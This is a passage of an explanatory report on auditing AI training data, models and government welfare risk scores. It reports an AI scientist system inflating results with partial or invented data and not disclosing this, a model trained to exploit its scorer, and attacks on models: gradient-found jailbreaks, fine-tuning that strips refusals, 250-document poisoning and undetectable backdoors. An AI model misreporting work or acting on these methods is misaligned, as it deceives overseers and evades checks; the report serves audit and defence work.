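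LAION then released the much larger LAION-5B, with 5.85 billion entries. To test whether the larger dataset was cleaner, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, ran hate-speech detection software on 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the English part of LAION-5B. The rate of hateful content was nearly 12% higher in LAION-5B, though the absolute change was small, from about 0.6% of captions to about 0.7%. One possible cause is that LAION had relaxed its CLIP filter, lowering the required match score from 0.3 to 0.28. The auditors also found that filtering out unsafe images left hateful captions behind, because the filter checked only the images. The detection software also has faults. It gave a hatefulness score of 0.902 out of 1 to a headline attacking Joe Biden's spending on illegal immigrants, which many readers would call partisan rather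 than hateful.

Searching for images of child sexual abuse is harder, because possessing them is a crime in most countries. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes such a search of LAION-5B at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse. According to a news story archived by the AI Incident Database, Thiel began with the links that LAION's own classifier had flagged. He then used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that reduces a picture to a fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. He also compared exact file hashes and found new candidates by searching for pictures that closely resembled the confirmed ones. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could, and nobody at Stanford had to view the material.

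404 Media reported that Thiel found 3,226 suspected entries and that outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. According to Tech Policy Press, about 30% of the links he checked were already dead, so he could not examine some of the pictures that earlier users of the dataset had downloaded.

LAION withdrew its datasets on 19 December 2023 (LAION, 2023). It complained that it had heard about the findings from Bloomberg a day before publication, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. Thiel told Tech Policy Press that an outside party had raised the problem earlier, without result. In 2021, LAION's lead engineer had written in a public chat that the organisation tried to remove such links but there was "no guarantee all of them are out".

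Cleaning the dataset took eight months. As LAION (2024) explains, child-protection groups in Britain and Canada supplied 16.2 million hashes of known abuse images and links. LAION had already computed hashes of the pictures in its dataset in early 2023, so that it would notice if someone replaced the picture at a listed address. It could therefore compare the two lists without opening any links. It found and removed 2,236 matches, including all 1,008 of the confirmed ones. In August 2024 it reissued the dataset as Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion entries.

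LAION also removed tens of millions of entries that merely looked suspicious. Someone with an old copy of the dataset can compare it with the new one and delete every row that has disappeared. Because LAION removed so many, the comparison doesn't reveal which few lead to abuse images.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit because many of the links are probably dead, but that limit covers only material that the organisations already knew about. Matching by exact hash can also miss copies that someone has resized or re-saved, because those changes alter the hash.

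Removing entries from a dataset does not change models already trained on them. Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen had all been trained on parts of LAION-5B. LAION could only urge people to delete or clean their copies, and Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that open datasets are difficult to clean when no central authority hosts the data.

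Related datasets need their own audits. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined DataComp CommonPool, a follow-up to LAION-5B that has 12.8 billion entries and overlaps substantially with it. Its makers had added a tool to blur faces, but Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed at least 100 million. They also estimate that the dataset contains at least 136,000 pictures of résumés, and they found credit card and passport numbers. Users had downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times by the time of the study.

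Closed datasets can also contain child sexual abuse material, and outsiders have to take the owner's word for what it finds. In January, Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) revealed that Amazon had reported hundreds of thousands of suspected items to the US clearing house for such material. Child-safety officials complained that Amazon had given no information about where the items came from. In April, Amazon (2026) told a US senator that it had flagged 1,098,047 items during 2025, and that human reviewers later found 4,376 of them to be real and the other 99.6% to be false alarms.

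Amazon deserves credit for scanning its data before training and removing everything it flagged. But it overstated the problem in its reports by a factor of about 250, and no outside auditor could have discovered this by searching the data, as Thiel searched LAION's.

### Tracing an answer to its training text

An auditor who notices a strange answer from one of the Allen Institute for AI's fully open OLMo models can look for its source with OLMoTrace. This tool, which the institute built, searches the training data for passages that match the answer word for word. It can search 3.2 billion documents, containing 4.6 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words), in a few seconds (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025).

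In one example, OLMo wrote, "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair". To trace an answer like this, OLMoTrace first finds the longest runs of tokens in it that also occur in the training data. Reading all the data for each run would take far too long, so OLMoTrace searches a sorted index built in advance. The index lists every position in the data in order of the text that follows it, much as a dictionary lists words. A computer can find where any phrase belongs by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion positions. If the data don't contain the whole phrase, the entry just before or just after its place in the list shares the longest possible opening with it, so OLMoTrace needs only one lookup per starting point to find the longest match.

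Many matches are everyday phrases that reveal nothing. To find the distinctive ones, OLMoTrace multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each run:

P(run) = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(token n)

Long runs and rare words make this product small. OLMoTrace keeps the runs with the smallest values, about one for every 20 tokens in the answer, or 23 for an answer of 458 tokens. It then fetches up to ten documents for each run, merges overlapping matches, and ranks the documents by how closely their vocabulary fits the whole conversation. The search took 4.46 seconds on average in a test with 98 real conversations.

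The user can then open the document, check its source and decide whether to believe it. The tool can also help auditors find private or copyrighted text in the training data, though this is awkward for the developer.

A match between a phrase in the model's answer and a training document doesn't prove that the model learned the phrase from that document. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matched documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. In their final tests, an AI judge gave the top-ranked document an average relevance score of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3. Many of the results were therefore only loosely related.

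OLMoTrace also misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables and functions. On passages longer than 15 tokens, its score for ranking the true source near the top was 30 to 45 percentage points below that of a rival method. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that occur in many unrelated documents.

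This kind of search works even less well for bias. If a model tends to picture a chief executive as a man, it probably learned to do so from a very large number of individually unremarkable captions, so an auditor has to look for the pattern by counting. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) did this in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, using all the pictures they could still download, about 91% of the original dataset. Software located the people in each picture, and three AI models labelled a sample of them by apparent gender and race. The team trained a classifier on the labels the models agreed on, then used it to label nearly 200 million people.

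Men, and people who looked Black or Middle Eastern, appeared with crime-related content more often than expected by chance. The team then measured gender bias in versions of CLIP and Stable Diffusion trained on the dataset. A linear formula based only on how often each gender appeared alongside particular words in the captions predicted 60–70% of that bias.

This is strong evidence that an auditor can learn something about the model by counting the data, although a correlation can't show what would happen if the developer rebalanced the data. The gender labels are more reliable than the racial ones. When two people labelled the same pictures by race, their agreement score was only 0.654, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The classifier agreed with them about as well (0.638).

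Tracing and counting both need the complete training data. The owner of a closed model could run OLMoTrace privately, but outsiders can't. Some laws now require a summary of the training data, but searching a summary wouldn't show whether the data contains a particular sentence.

### What access to the weights permits

Most outside audits of leading closed models have relied on asking the models questions and reading the answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this leaves out most of the useful techniques, and they distinguish four kinds of access.

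| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Run test questions and try attacks by hand |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible output | Use that information to guide a search for failures |
| White-box | Weights, internal activity and the ability to retrain the model | Calculate attacks, inspect what the model represents, and modify it |
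| Outside-the-box | Data, code, documents, internal test results and details of deployment | Trace faults to their sources and check the developer's decisions |

An open-weight release gives everyone white-box access but little outside-the-box information, so the model can be easy to test and hard to explain.

Published weights let an auditor run very large tests on a version of the model that won't change. Suppose a hiring model accepts 51% of men and 50% of equally qualified women. A simple comparison needs about 39,000 applications from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual standard of statistical significance. A company that hosts the model could limit how many applications the auditor can submit, or replace the model halfway through the test. An auditor with the weights can run all 78,000 applications on their own computers, publish the results and let a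 critic repeat the test on exactly the same model.

White-box access also makes it easier to find rare failures. The auditor can calculate a gradient, which shows how a slight change to each part of the input would alter the output, and a program can follow the gradient towards an input that makes the model misbehave. With only black-box access, the auditor has to search by trial and error. Gradients are harder to use on text than on pictures, because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount, but researchers have found ways around this. Some of the resulting attacks look like gibberish, so a person testing the model by hand would be unlikely to find them. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such a search on an open model and then trying the result on the closed ones.

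An auditor can also examine activations, the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. An auditor with black-box access who suspects that a model gives conservatives and liberals different answers can only compare examples. White-box access also lets the auditor train a small classifier to predict a user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably has no usable record of the user's politics and so can't tailor its answers to them, though the information may be there in a form the classifier can't read. A successful prediction doesn't prove sycophancy either, since a model can represent a user's politics without using that information in its answers.

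Finally, the auditor can change the model and test it again. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a small amount of further training on harmful examples can remove nearly all of that resistance. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it. Testing only the original version would miss what the model can do after such retraining.

Direct comparisons of auditors with different access are rare. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden goal, which was to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the goal. The fourth team failed, but it could only question the model. Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate,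 and the experiment can't show whether the weights or the data helped more.

Black-box tests are still useful. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include them, because they show how the system behaves in practice and work regardless of its internal design. The paper overstates its case when it calls the results guaranteed to be faithful to that behaviour, since, as Casper and colleagues point out, a developer who knows the test questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. But the basic argument is sound, especially for a service whose filters and system prompt affect the answers.

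Developers can give auditors white-box access to a model without publishing it. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work inside the developer's offices, as nuclear inspectors do at reactors, or run their tests remotely without being able to copy the weights. Either arrangement would let a few chosen people examine a closed model thoroughly, whereas publication lets anyone examine it, including auditors the developer would not have chosen.

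### Auditors with and without the working records

The value of outside-the-box information is easier to measure. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) measured it for AI scientist systems, which choose a research question, write code, run experiments and write a paper about the results. The study tested two open-source examples, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on an artificial puzzle that could not have appeared in either system's training data.

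In some trials, the team randomly reversed 20% of the correct answers in the test data, so a valid method should score about 80% at best. The AI Scientist v2 twice reported 100%. The code and logs showed that it had sometimes used only part of the data or invented an easier dataset, and it did not always disclose this in its papers. A reader with only the paper might have mistaken the score for a real success.

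Luo and colleagues then tested how much the records help an auditor. For each of four kinds of flaw, they assembled 200 research projects, half of them flawed. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, audited each project twice, once with the paper alone and once with the paper, logs and code.

| Flaw | Detected from paper alone | Detected with logs and code | False alarms from paper alone | False alarms with logs and code |
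|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable tests | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Letting test data into training | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misusing measures of success | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best results | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| Overall | 47.0% | 78.3% | 44.3% | 30.0% |

The auditor was right 51.4% of the time with the paper alone, barely better than chance, and 74.0% of the time with the logs and code. The gain was largest for cases where test data had leaked into training, which an auditor can see in the code but rarely in the paper.

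The false alarms would be a serious problem outside the experiment. Half of the projects in the experiment were flawed. If only one in twenty were flawed, an auditor with the same detection and false-alarm rates would be correct for about 12% of the projects it flagged, and someone would have to check all the others. The study tested only an AI auditor, so a human expert might do better or worse.

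The records were also accurate. Where a flaw was rare or absent, the team added it by hand, and when it put test data into the training set, it updated the logs to show this. A developer who wanted to hide a flaw would instead edit the logs to remove evidence of it. The results therefore apply best to mistakes and carelessness, which may well be more common than fraud.

### An outside evaluation of Kimi K3

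Governments now test open-weight models regularly. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, has evaluated the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute jointly tested how well Moonshot's Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models tried to take over a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models managed six and seven. In another test, the models had to exploit 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The best models were able to run arbitrary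 code in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 was unable to do so in any.

The evaluation also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. That is a fault in the broad sense, and Moonshot's customers could not easily have measured it themselves. But the simulated network was easier to attack than a real one, because nobody was defending it and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm.

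This outside evaluation of an open-weight model didn't depend on open weights. The two institutes published their results on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and before Moonshot was due to release the weights. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a few tests. They had also tested the US models with some safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer can't do. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can repeat the tests on Kimi K3 or add new ones.

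These results were soon out of date. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's next model matched a leading closed model from June on three new simulated networks. Each evaluation covers one version of a model, so every new release needs its own. The evaluations also measured how much harm a model could do when asked, and weren't designed to find bias or deliberately hidden behaviour.

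### Backdoors that an audit can miss

Casper and colleagues list backdoors among the failures that black-box tests can't reliably detect, since an auditor would have to find the trigger by chance. Published data and weights give auditors more to examine, but they don't make detection reliable.

Planting a backdoor may take very little data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on text that included poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The trained models answered normally unless a prompt contained the trigger, in which case they produced gibberish.

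About 250 documents were enough to plant the backdoor in models of every size, although the largest model had learned from more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents did not work reliably. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The backdoor was harmless, and the result may not hold for much larger models or more complicated behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

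An auditor would be unlikely to find so few documents by reading samples. If 250 were hidden among OLMo's 3.2 billion training documents, someone who read 100,000 at random would have a 0.8% chance of seeing even one. An auditor who already knew the trigger could find them all in seconds with an index like OLMoTrace's. Publishing the data therefore helps auditors investigate a suspected backdoor much more than it helps them notice one.

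Scanners try to find the trigger from the weights. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that works because models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. It gets a model to repeat fragments of its training data, then tests which fragments cause unusual patterns in the model's activity and answers. This doesn't require knowing the trigger or the hidden behaviour in advance.

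The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) that the researchers had trained to give a fixed response to a trigger. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

That uncertainty matters because most models are presumably clean. Suppose one model in a thousand has a backdoor, and the scanner detects 88% of backdoors with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In a library of 100,000 models, it would correctly flag 88 models, miss 12, and wrongly flag about 1,000. Backdoors that produce varied responses are harder to detect than those that produce a fixed response, and an attacker who has read about the scanner can design a backdoor to avoid it.

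Another method monitors the model's activations as it runs. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic trained simple classifiers on the activations of models with planted backdoors. The classifiers scored a triggered response higher than a normal one in more than 99% of comparisons. But they can detect the hidden behaviour only once it has been triggered, so they might protect a running service but can't show beforehand that a model has no backdoor. Anthropic also planted these backdoors itself, and one that arose in some other way might look different inside the model.

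If some standard cryptographic assumptions are correct, no scanner can catch every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this in two settings.

In one type of backdoor, the auditor can query the model but cannot inspect its weights. The attacker adds a hidden check to the model for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker can hide a valid signature in tiny changes to an input, which makes the model give whatever answer the attacker wants. Anyone else would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most internet security does. The method works on any model that sorts inputs into categories, but an auditor with the weights might notice the signature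 check.

In the other setting, the auditor is worse off despite having the complete model and its training data. Some training methods begin by drawing random numbers. The attacker, who trains the model, draws them from a slightly different distribution that conceals a secret pattern, then follows the normal training procedure on honest data. To detect the backdoor, the auditor would have to tell the two distributions apart. The proof shows that this is as hard as continuous learning with errors, a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time.

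This stronger result covers only certain simple models, chiefly ones built on a technique called random Fourier features. It rules out a general guarantee that an auditor with enough skill and full access will find every backdoor, but it doesn't prove that anyone can hide one this well in a large language model.

In 2024, Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a user can sometimes cancel an undetectable backdoor's effect without finding it, provided the correct answers follow certain simple mathematical patterns. The attack on the complete model depends on the trainer secretly choosing the random numbers. If the trainer had to take them from a public source, and outsiders could check this by rebuilding the model from its data, the trainer could no longer plant the backdoor this way.

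## Opening government decision systems to find bias

Unlike people who look for backdoors, people who look for bias don't have to guess the trigger, because they know in advance which groups to compare, such as women and men, or citizens and foreigners. Journalists and campaigners have made these comparisons on several European welfare systems used to choose whom to investigate. Some got much more help from the authorities than others.

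### How a benefits risk score works

Welfare agencies can't investigate everyone they pay, so some use a model to choose whom to investigate. The model combines facts from each person's file, such as age, income and household, into a risk score, often between 0 and 1. It learns how to combine them from past cases in which an investigator recorded whether anything was wrong, which can mean an honest mistake as well as fraud.

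The agency then investigates people whose scores exceed a threshold, or ranks everyone and starts with the highest scores. Investigators may ask for bank statements or visit someone's home, and a small error in the paperwork can cost a person part of their benefit.

An outsider needs different material for different questions about bias:

- The code or a list of inputs shows whether the model uses gender or nationality directly. It doesn't show whether another input, such as language, stands in for them.
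- With the weights, an auditor can score two imaginary people who differ in one respect and see how much that difference matters.
- The files of real recipients show how many people in each group the system selects.
- The results of past investigations show whether the model is wrong more often about one group. Results from randomly chosen people are the most useful, because an agency finds mistakes only where it looks.

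### Two fairness measures that can conflict

The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who have done nothing wrong. The false positive rate is the share of people who have done nothing wrong whom the model flags anyway. They sound alike but have different denominators:

False discovery rate = wrongly flagged ÷ everyone flagged

False positive rate = wrongly flagged ÷ everyone who did nothing wrong

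Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and 100 people in group A and 300 in group B have an error in their claim. The model flags 100 people in A, of whom 50 have an error, and 300 in B, of whom 150 do. The false discovery rate is 50% in both groups, so the model is fair by that measure. But the false positive rate is 5.6% in A (50 of 900) and 21.4% in B (150 of 700), so a person with no error in their claim is almost four times as likely to face an investigation in B as in A.

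Better programming would not necessarily remove the conflict. If p is the share of a group with errors, D the false discovery rate and T the share of errors that the model catches, then:

False positive rate = p/(1 − p) × D/(1 − D) × T

If a model catches the same share of cases with errors in two groups, and the same share of its flags are correct in both, its false positive rate (the share of error-free cases it flags) must be higher in the group where errors are more common. The only exception is a model that never flags a case wrongly. Publishing the code doesn't settle which kind of equality matters more, so someone still has to decide.

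### Rotterdam

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model built with the consultancy Accenture to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. The model flagged about 1,000 of them for investigation in an average year. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent nearly two years obtaining the system and published its findings with the magazine WIRED in 2023.

The city handed over the training code, the list of 315 inputs, its own performance tests and eventually the model. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each input instead. But it accidentally included the underlying records, without names or postcodes, in the file that drew the charts. Feathers (2023) notes in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that most municipalities disclose less. Lighthouse Reports had approached dozens of cities, and no other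 gave it this much.

Rotterdam's model consisted of 500 decision trees. Each tree used up to nine questions about a person and corrected the errors of the trees before it. Nobody can work out the effect of being a woman by reading 500 trees, so the journalists ran the model. They made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and compared the scores. They tested the other inputs the same way.

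With everything else equal, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to score in the top tenth as people with good Dutch. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men. Parents were over-represented in the top tenth by a factor of almost 1.7, mostly because of other traits associated with parenthood. Changing only whether a person had a child gave a factor of 1.09. A made-up migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be in the top tenth as a single Dutch man. The journalists built that last comparison from traits they already knew raised the score, so it shows how the effects add up rather than what happened to a typical recipient.

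The leaked records also revealed a weakness that no one could have found from the model file alone. Age was by far the most important input, and younger people scored higher, but the training data included only 52 people under 27. A representative dataset of the same size would have included about 880.

Because the city withheld the outcomes of past investigations, Lighthouse Reports could not calculate either of the error rates above. It could still test for statistical parity, which requires the model to flag the same share of each group. But if young people really do make more mistakes, even a good model would fail that test by flagging more of them. By the city's own tests, its model was only 50% better than picking people at random. Random checks found some breach of the rules in about 21% of cases, so checks on people the model selected would have found one in about 32%, and roughly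 two-thirds of those people would have done nothing wrong.

Rotterdam accepted the findings and said its own tests had shown much the same. It had changed the inputs four times before it stopped using the model in 2021. According to WIRED's account on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's site, government-backed auditors criticised the system that year, partly because people could not tell whether it had flagged them. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes) credits the journalists with ending the system in 2023, but the city had stopped using it two years earlier.

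They have a stronger case when they argue that officials could have spotted the bias before launch by looking critically at the model's categories. The officials didn't need outside help, because the city's code included a script to check whether the model selected too many people of a given gender, age or district. Rotterdam confirmed that nobody had used it.

### The French family-benefits score

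France's family-benefits agency, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), scores more than 13 million households every month. It kept the current code secret for years, but in March 2023 it gave parts of some old versions to La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights group. Lighthouse Reports' *France's Digital Inquisition* describes how the newsroom and Le Monde also examined the system using freedom-of-information laws. According to The Connexion, CNAF's director, Nicolas Grivel, told staff in December 2023 that they had "nothing to be ashamed of".

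On 15 January 2026, CNAF published the code for a new version of its algorithm, which it had started using that month to estimate whether a household has been overpaid by more than €600 over six months. According to CNAF's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), the agency left out nationality, gender and address to limit the risk of discrimination. It also chose logistic regression, a simple method that gives each input a coefficient. The coefficients are published, so anyone can see what raises a score.

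La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a court filing, lists the coefficients as odds ratios, the factors by which each characteristic multiplies the odds of an overpayment. In the part of the model that covers recent months, receiving more than €1,400 a month in benefits multiplies the odds by 2.9. Receiving more than €250 a month of a top-up for low-paid workers multiplies them by 2.6, and having a partner without a job by 1.3. An income of twice the minimum wage multiplies the odds by 0.4.

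The effects of these factors multiply, so a reader can calculate their combined effect, which nobody could do for Rotterdam's 500 decision trees. A household with the first three characteristics has 2.9 × 2.6 × 1.3, or about 9.8, times the odds of an otherwise identical household in the baseline category for each. If the baseline household's risk were 5%, the other household's would be about 34%.

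Reading the code alone would still mislead someone checking for bias by nationality. An internal CNAF study compared recipients in the top 5% of scores with all recipients. The campaigners report that couples with one or two foreign partners were over-represented in that top group under both the old model and the new one. The new model doesn't use nationality, so other inputs must correlate with it. Only CNAF had the files needed to discover this, and the study became public evidence because some of the campaigners sat on the agency's ethics committee and had received a copy.

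Single parents are the best-documented group. CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025), the minutes of a committee meeting, records that 31% of single parents had a long-running overpayment, compared with 18% of all recipients. Giving them higher scores therefore has some basis. But under the older model they made up 49% of the top 1% of scores, though they accounted for only 27% of the long and large overpayments. Selecting only from the top of a ranking magnifies a difference in average risk, and inspectors check nearly everyone in that top 1%.

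CNAF expects single parents' share of the list to fall to between 40% and 43% if it checks the top 5% instead. But the list would be five times as long, so the number of single parents under investigation would rise from about 69,000 to between 276,000 and 297,000.

The two sides also describe the system's scale differently. CNAF points out that the algorithm prompted fewer than 1% of its 31.5 million checks in 2024. Most of those checks were automatic data comparisons, and the algorithm prompted 6.5% of the checks that inspectors carried out. Lighthouse Reports found that the algorithm had flagged seven in ten of the people who faced the most invasive investigations. All of these figures can be right, but the last matters most to people who face an inspector's visit.

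In October 2024, fifteen organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring. Ten more have since joined them, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), and the national ombudsman has told the court that the algorithm discriminates. CNAF says it needs facts such as family situation to calculate benefits. The campaigners reply that needing a fact to pay someone doesn't justify using it to decide whom to investigate, and they are right that these are separate questions. CNAF has a better argument about income. Most of the benefits prone to error go to people with low incomes, so any checks that target errors will fall on them, and the only real alternative is random checks.

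The campaigners expected a hearing in spring 2026. At the end of January, they were still asking for the code for the 2018 model, which was in use when they brought the case.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems from the start. Its Smart Check model was meant to flag new welfare applications that deserved a closer look. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share that found problems, and no bias against vulnerable groups. The model used 15 inputs, none of them gender or ethnicity, and was of a type designed to let people see what each input does. When Lighthouse Reports requested the code and documents in January 2023, the city sent them immediately.

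Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and returned the totals. Unlike the Rotterdam data, the totals included outcomes. The figures for the original model show the conflict between fairness measures in real data.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
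| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |

The model was biased against Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate, and against foreign applicants by every other measure. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as Westerners to be wrongly flagged for investigation. The city chose to equalise this measure so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations.

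To correct this, the city reweighted the training data. Among past applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from Westerners and less to those from non-Westerners. It did the opposite among those that had not. This weakened the link the model had learned between nationality and suspicion. The original gap nearly disappeared, but the gap in false discovery rates widened, as did the difference between full-time parents and everyone else, which the city had not tried to correct.

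From June to August 2023, the city used the new model on all incoming applications. Bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than foreigners and women 22% more often than men. The model also led to more investigations, but the share that found problems was not noticeably higher. Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low. More than half the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary use. It is harder to explain why the bias reversed. Amsterdam announced in November 2023 that it was shelving the project.

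MIT Technology Review's 2025 story, on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's site, describes two opposing views of the experiment. De Koning, who worked on Smart Check for the city, saw it as progress towards a fairer and more open welfare system. The critic de Zwart thought it endangered welfare recipients' rights in a way no technical adjustment could fix. The pilot supports de Zwart's doubts about technical fixes, but it doesn't show that human caseworkers do better. Amsterdam's caseworkers had also been biased, wrongly investigating women more often than men. The city knew this only because it had measured its old process to judge the new one.

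### A fault in New York's DNA software

In the welfare cases, most of the evidence came from running a model or counting its results. A criminal case in New York shows that reading code can reveal a faulty rule written by people.

New York City's medical examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool, which estimated how strongly a mixture of several people's DNA pointed to a suspect. The office used it in more than 1,300 cases and refused to let defence experts see the code. In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered the office to show it to one, Nathaniel Adams, who found an undisclosed function. The function dropped a location on the genome from the calculation if the genetic variants found there together made up nearly all of those in the population. In 2017 Caproni unsealed the code at the request of the news organisation ProPublica, which published it.

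Publishing the code allowed a team led by the computer scientist Jeanna Matthews to run the program in 2019 on 439 samples from the office's own validation study. The function dropped data from 104 of them (23.7%) and tended to make people whose DNA was not in a sample look more likely to have contributed to it. The office had defended the program but had already replaced it by the time the code became public. Replacing it did not remedy any harm to people convicted earlier.

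### Registers and fairness tools

People can't ask for a system's code unless they know the system exists. Some governments therefore publish algorithm registers, which are public lists of the systems they use. For example, the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry on Smart Check gives the system's purpose, an email address for questions, the privacy and human-rights assessments the city carried out, and the fact that it is out of use.

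A register entry is a good starting point for a records request, if the system has one. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems across 70 national government bodies and found only 5% of them in the register. The systems missing from a voluntary register may also be the ones officials least want to discuss. Lighthouse Reports obtained its evidence on Rotterdam and Amsterdam through records requests and negotiation, and a register entry could not have replaced the model file or the outcome data.

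Auditors who do get the data can choose from many free tools for measuring bias, but few are well maintained. Mim, Zohra and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects*, searched GitHub and found 62 tools. Only 32% had received any code changes within the past year (20 of the 62, according to Mim's 2025 paper *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering*).

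An abandoned tool may still work, since the formula for a false positive rate doesn't change, but the software around it goes out of date, and an agency may have to repair the tool before using it. More tools would not have helped Rotterdam, which had a working script and didn't use it. Agencies also have to choose the right measure themselves, and AI Fairness 360, a well-known toolkit from IBM, offers more than 70.

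### Gaming, privacy and the power to act

Authorities worry that publishing a risk score will help people cheat it. La Quadrature du Net pointed out to the court that CNAF was still defending the secrecy of its code in a brief of 20 January 2026, five days after publishing that code. Most of the inputs are difficult to exploit. For example, someone could lower their score by claiming less in benefits, but they would then receive less money.

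A few inputs are easier to game. French benefit forms now arrive with the household's income filled in, and people can correct it. CNAF (2025) told its ethics committee that households which lowered the figure by €150 on at least two quarterly forms were 2.9 times as likely to have the kind of overpayment it was looking for. A cheat who reads this could make smaller corrections, and an honest person might be afraid to correct a real mistake. Random checks protect best against gaming because there is no rule to evade, and CNAF already carries out some.

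Privacy is a stronger reason for withholding material. Rotterdam's records had no names, but 315 facts about a person may identify them anyway. Amsterdam's arrangement protected applicants and still gave outsiders the error rates they needed. However, outsiders had to trust the city's totals. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of manipulation, but the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results. An independent auditor who ran the tests on the city's computers would remove most of the need for trust.

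The strongest objection is that publication gives nobody the power to change anything. Both Dutch cities stopped using their models before the journalists published, after tests by officials who had the authority to act on the results. Rotterdam said it opened its system partly to learn from outsiders. That is a reasonable aim, but it did not help the people the city had already investigated.

In France, publication has not stopped the scoring. CNAF has an ethics committee, plans to monitor the new model's effects, and has raised the minimum time between checks on the same household from 12 or 18 months to 24. These are real concessions, but CNAF decides whether to keep them. The campaigners went to court because a judge can order the agency to stop scoring.

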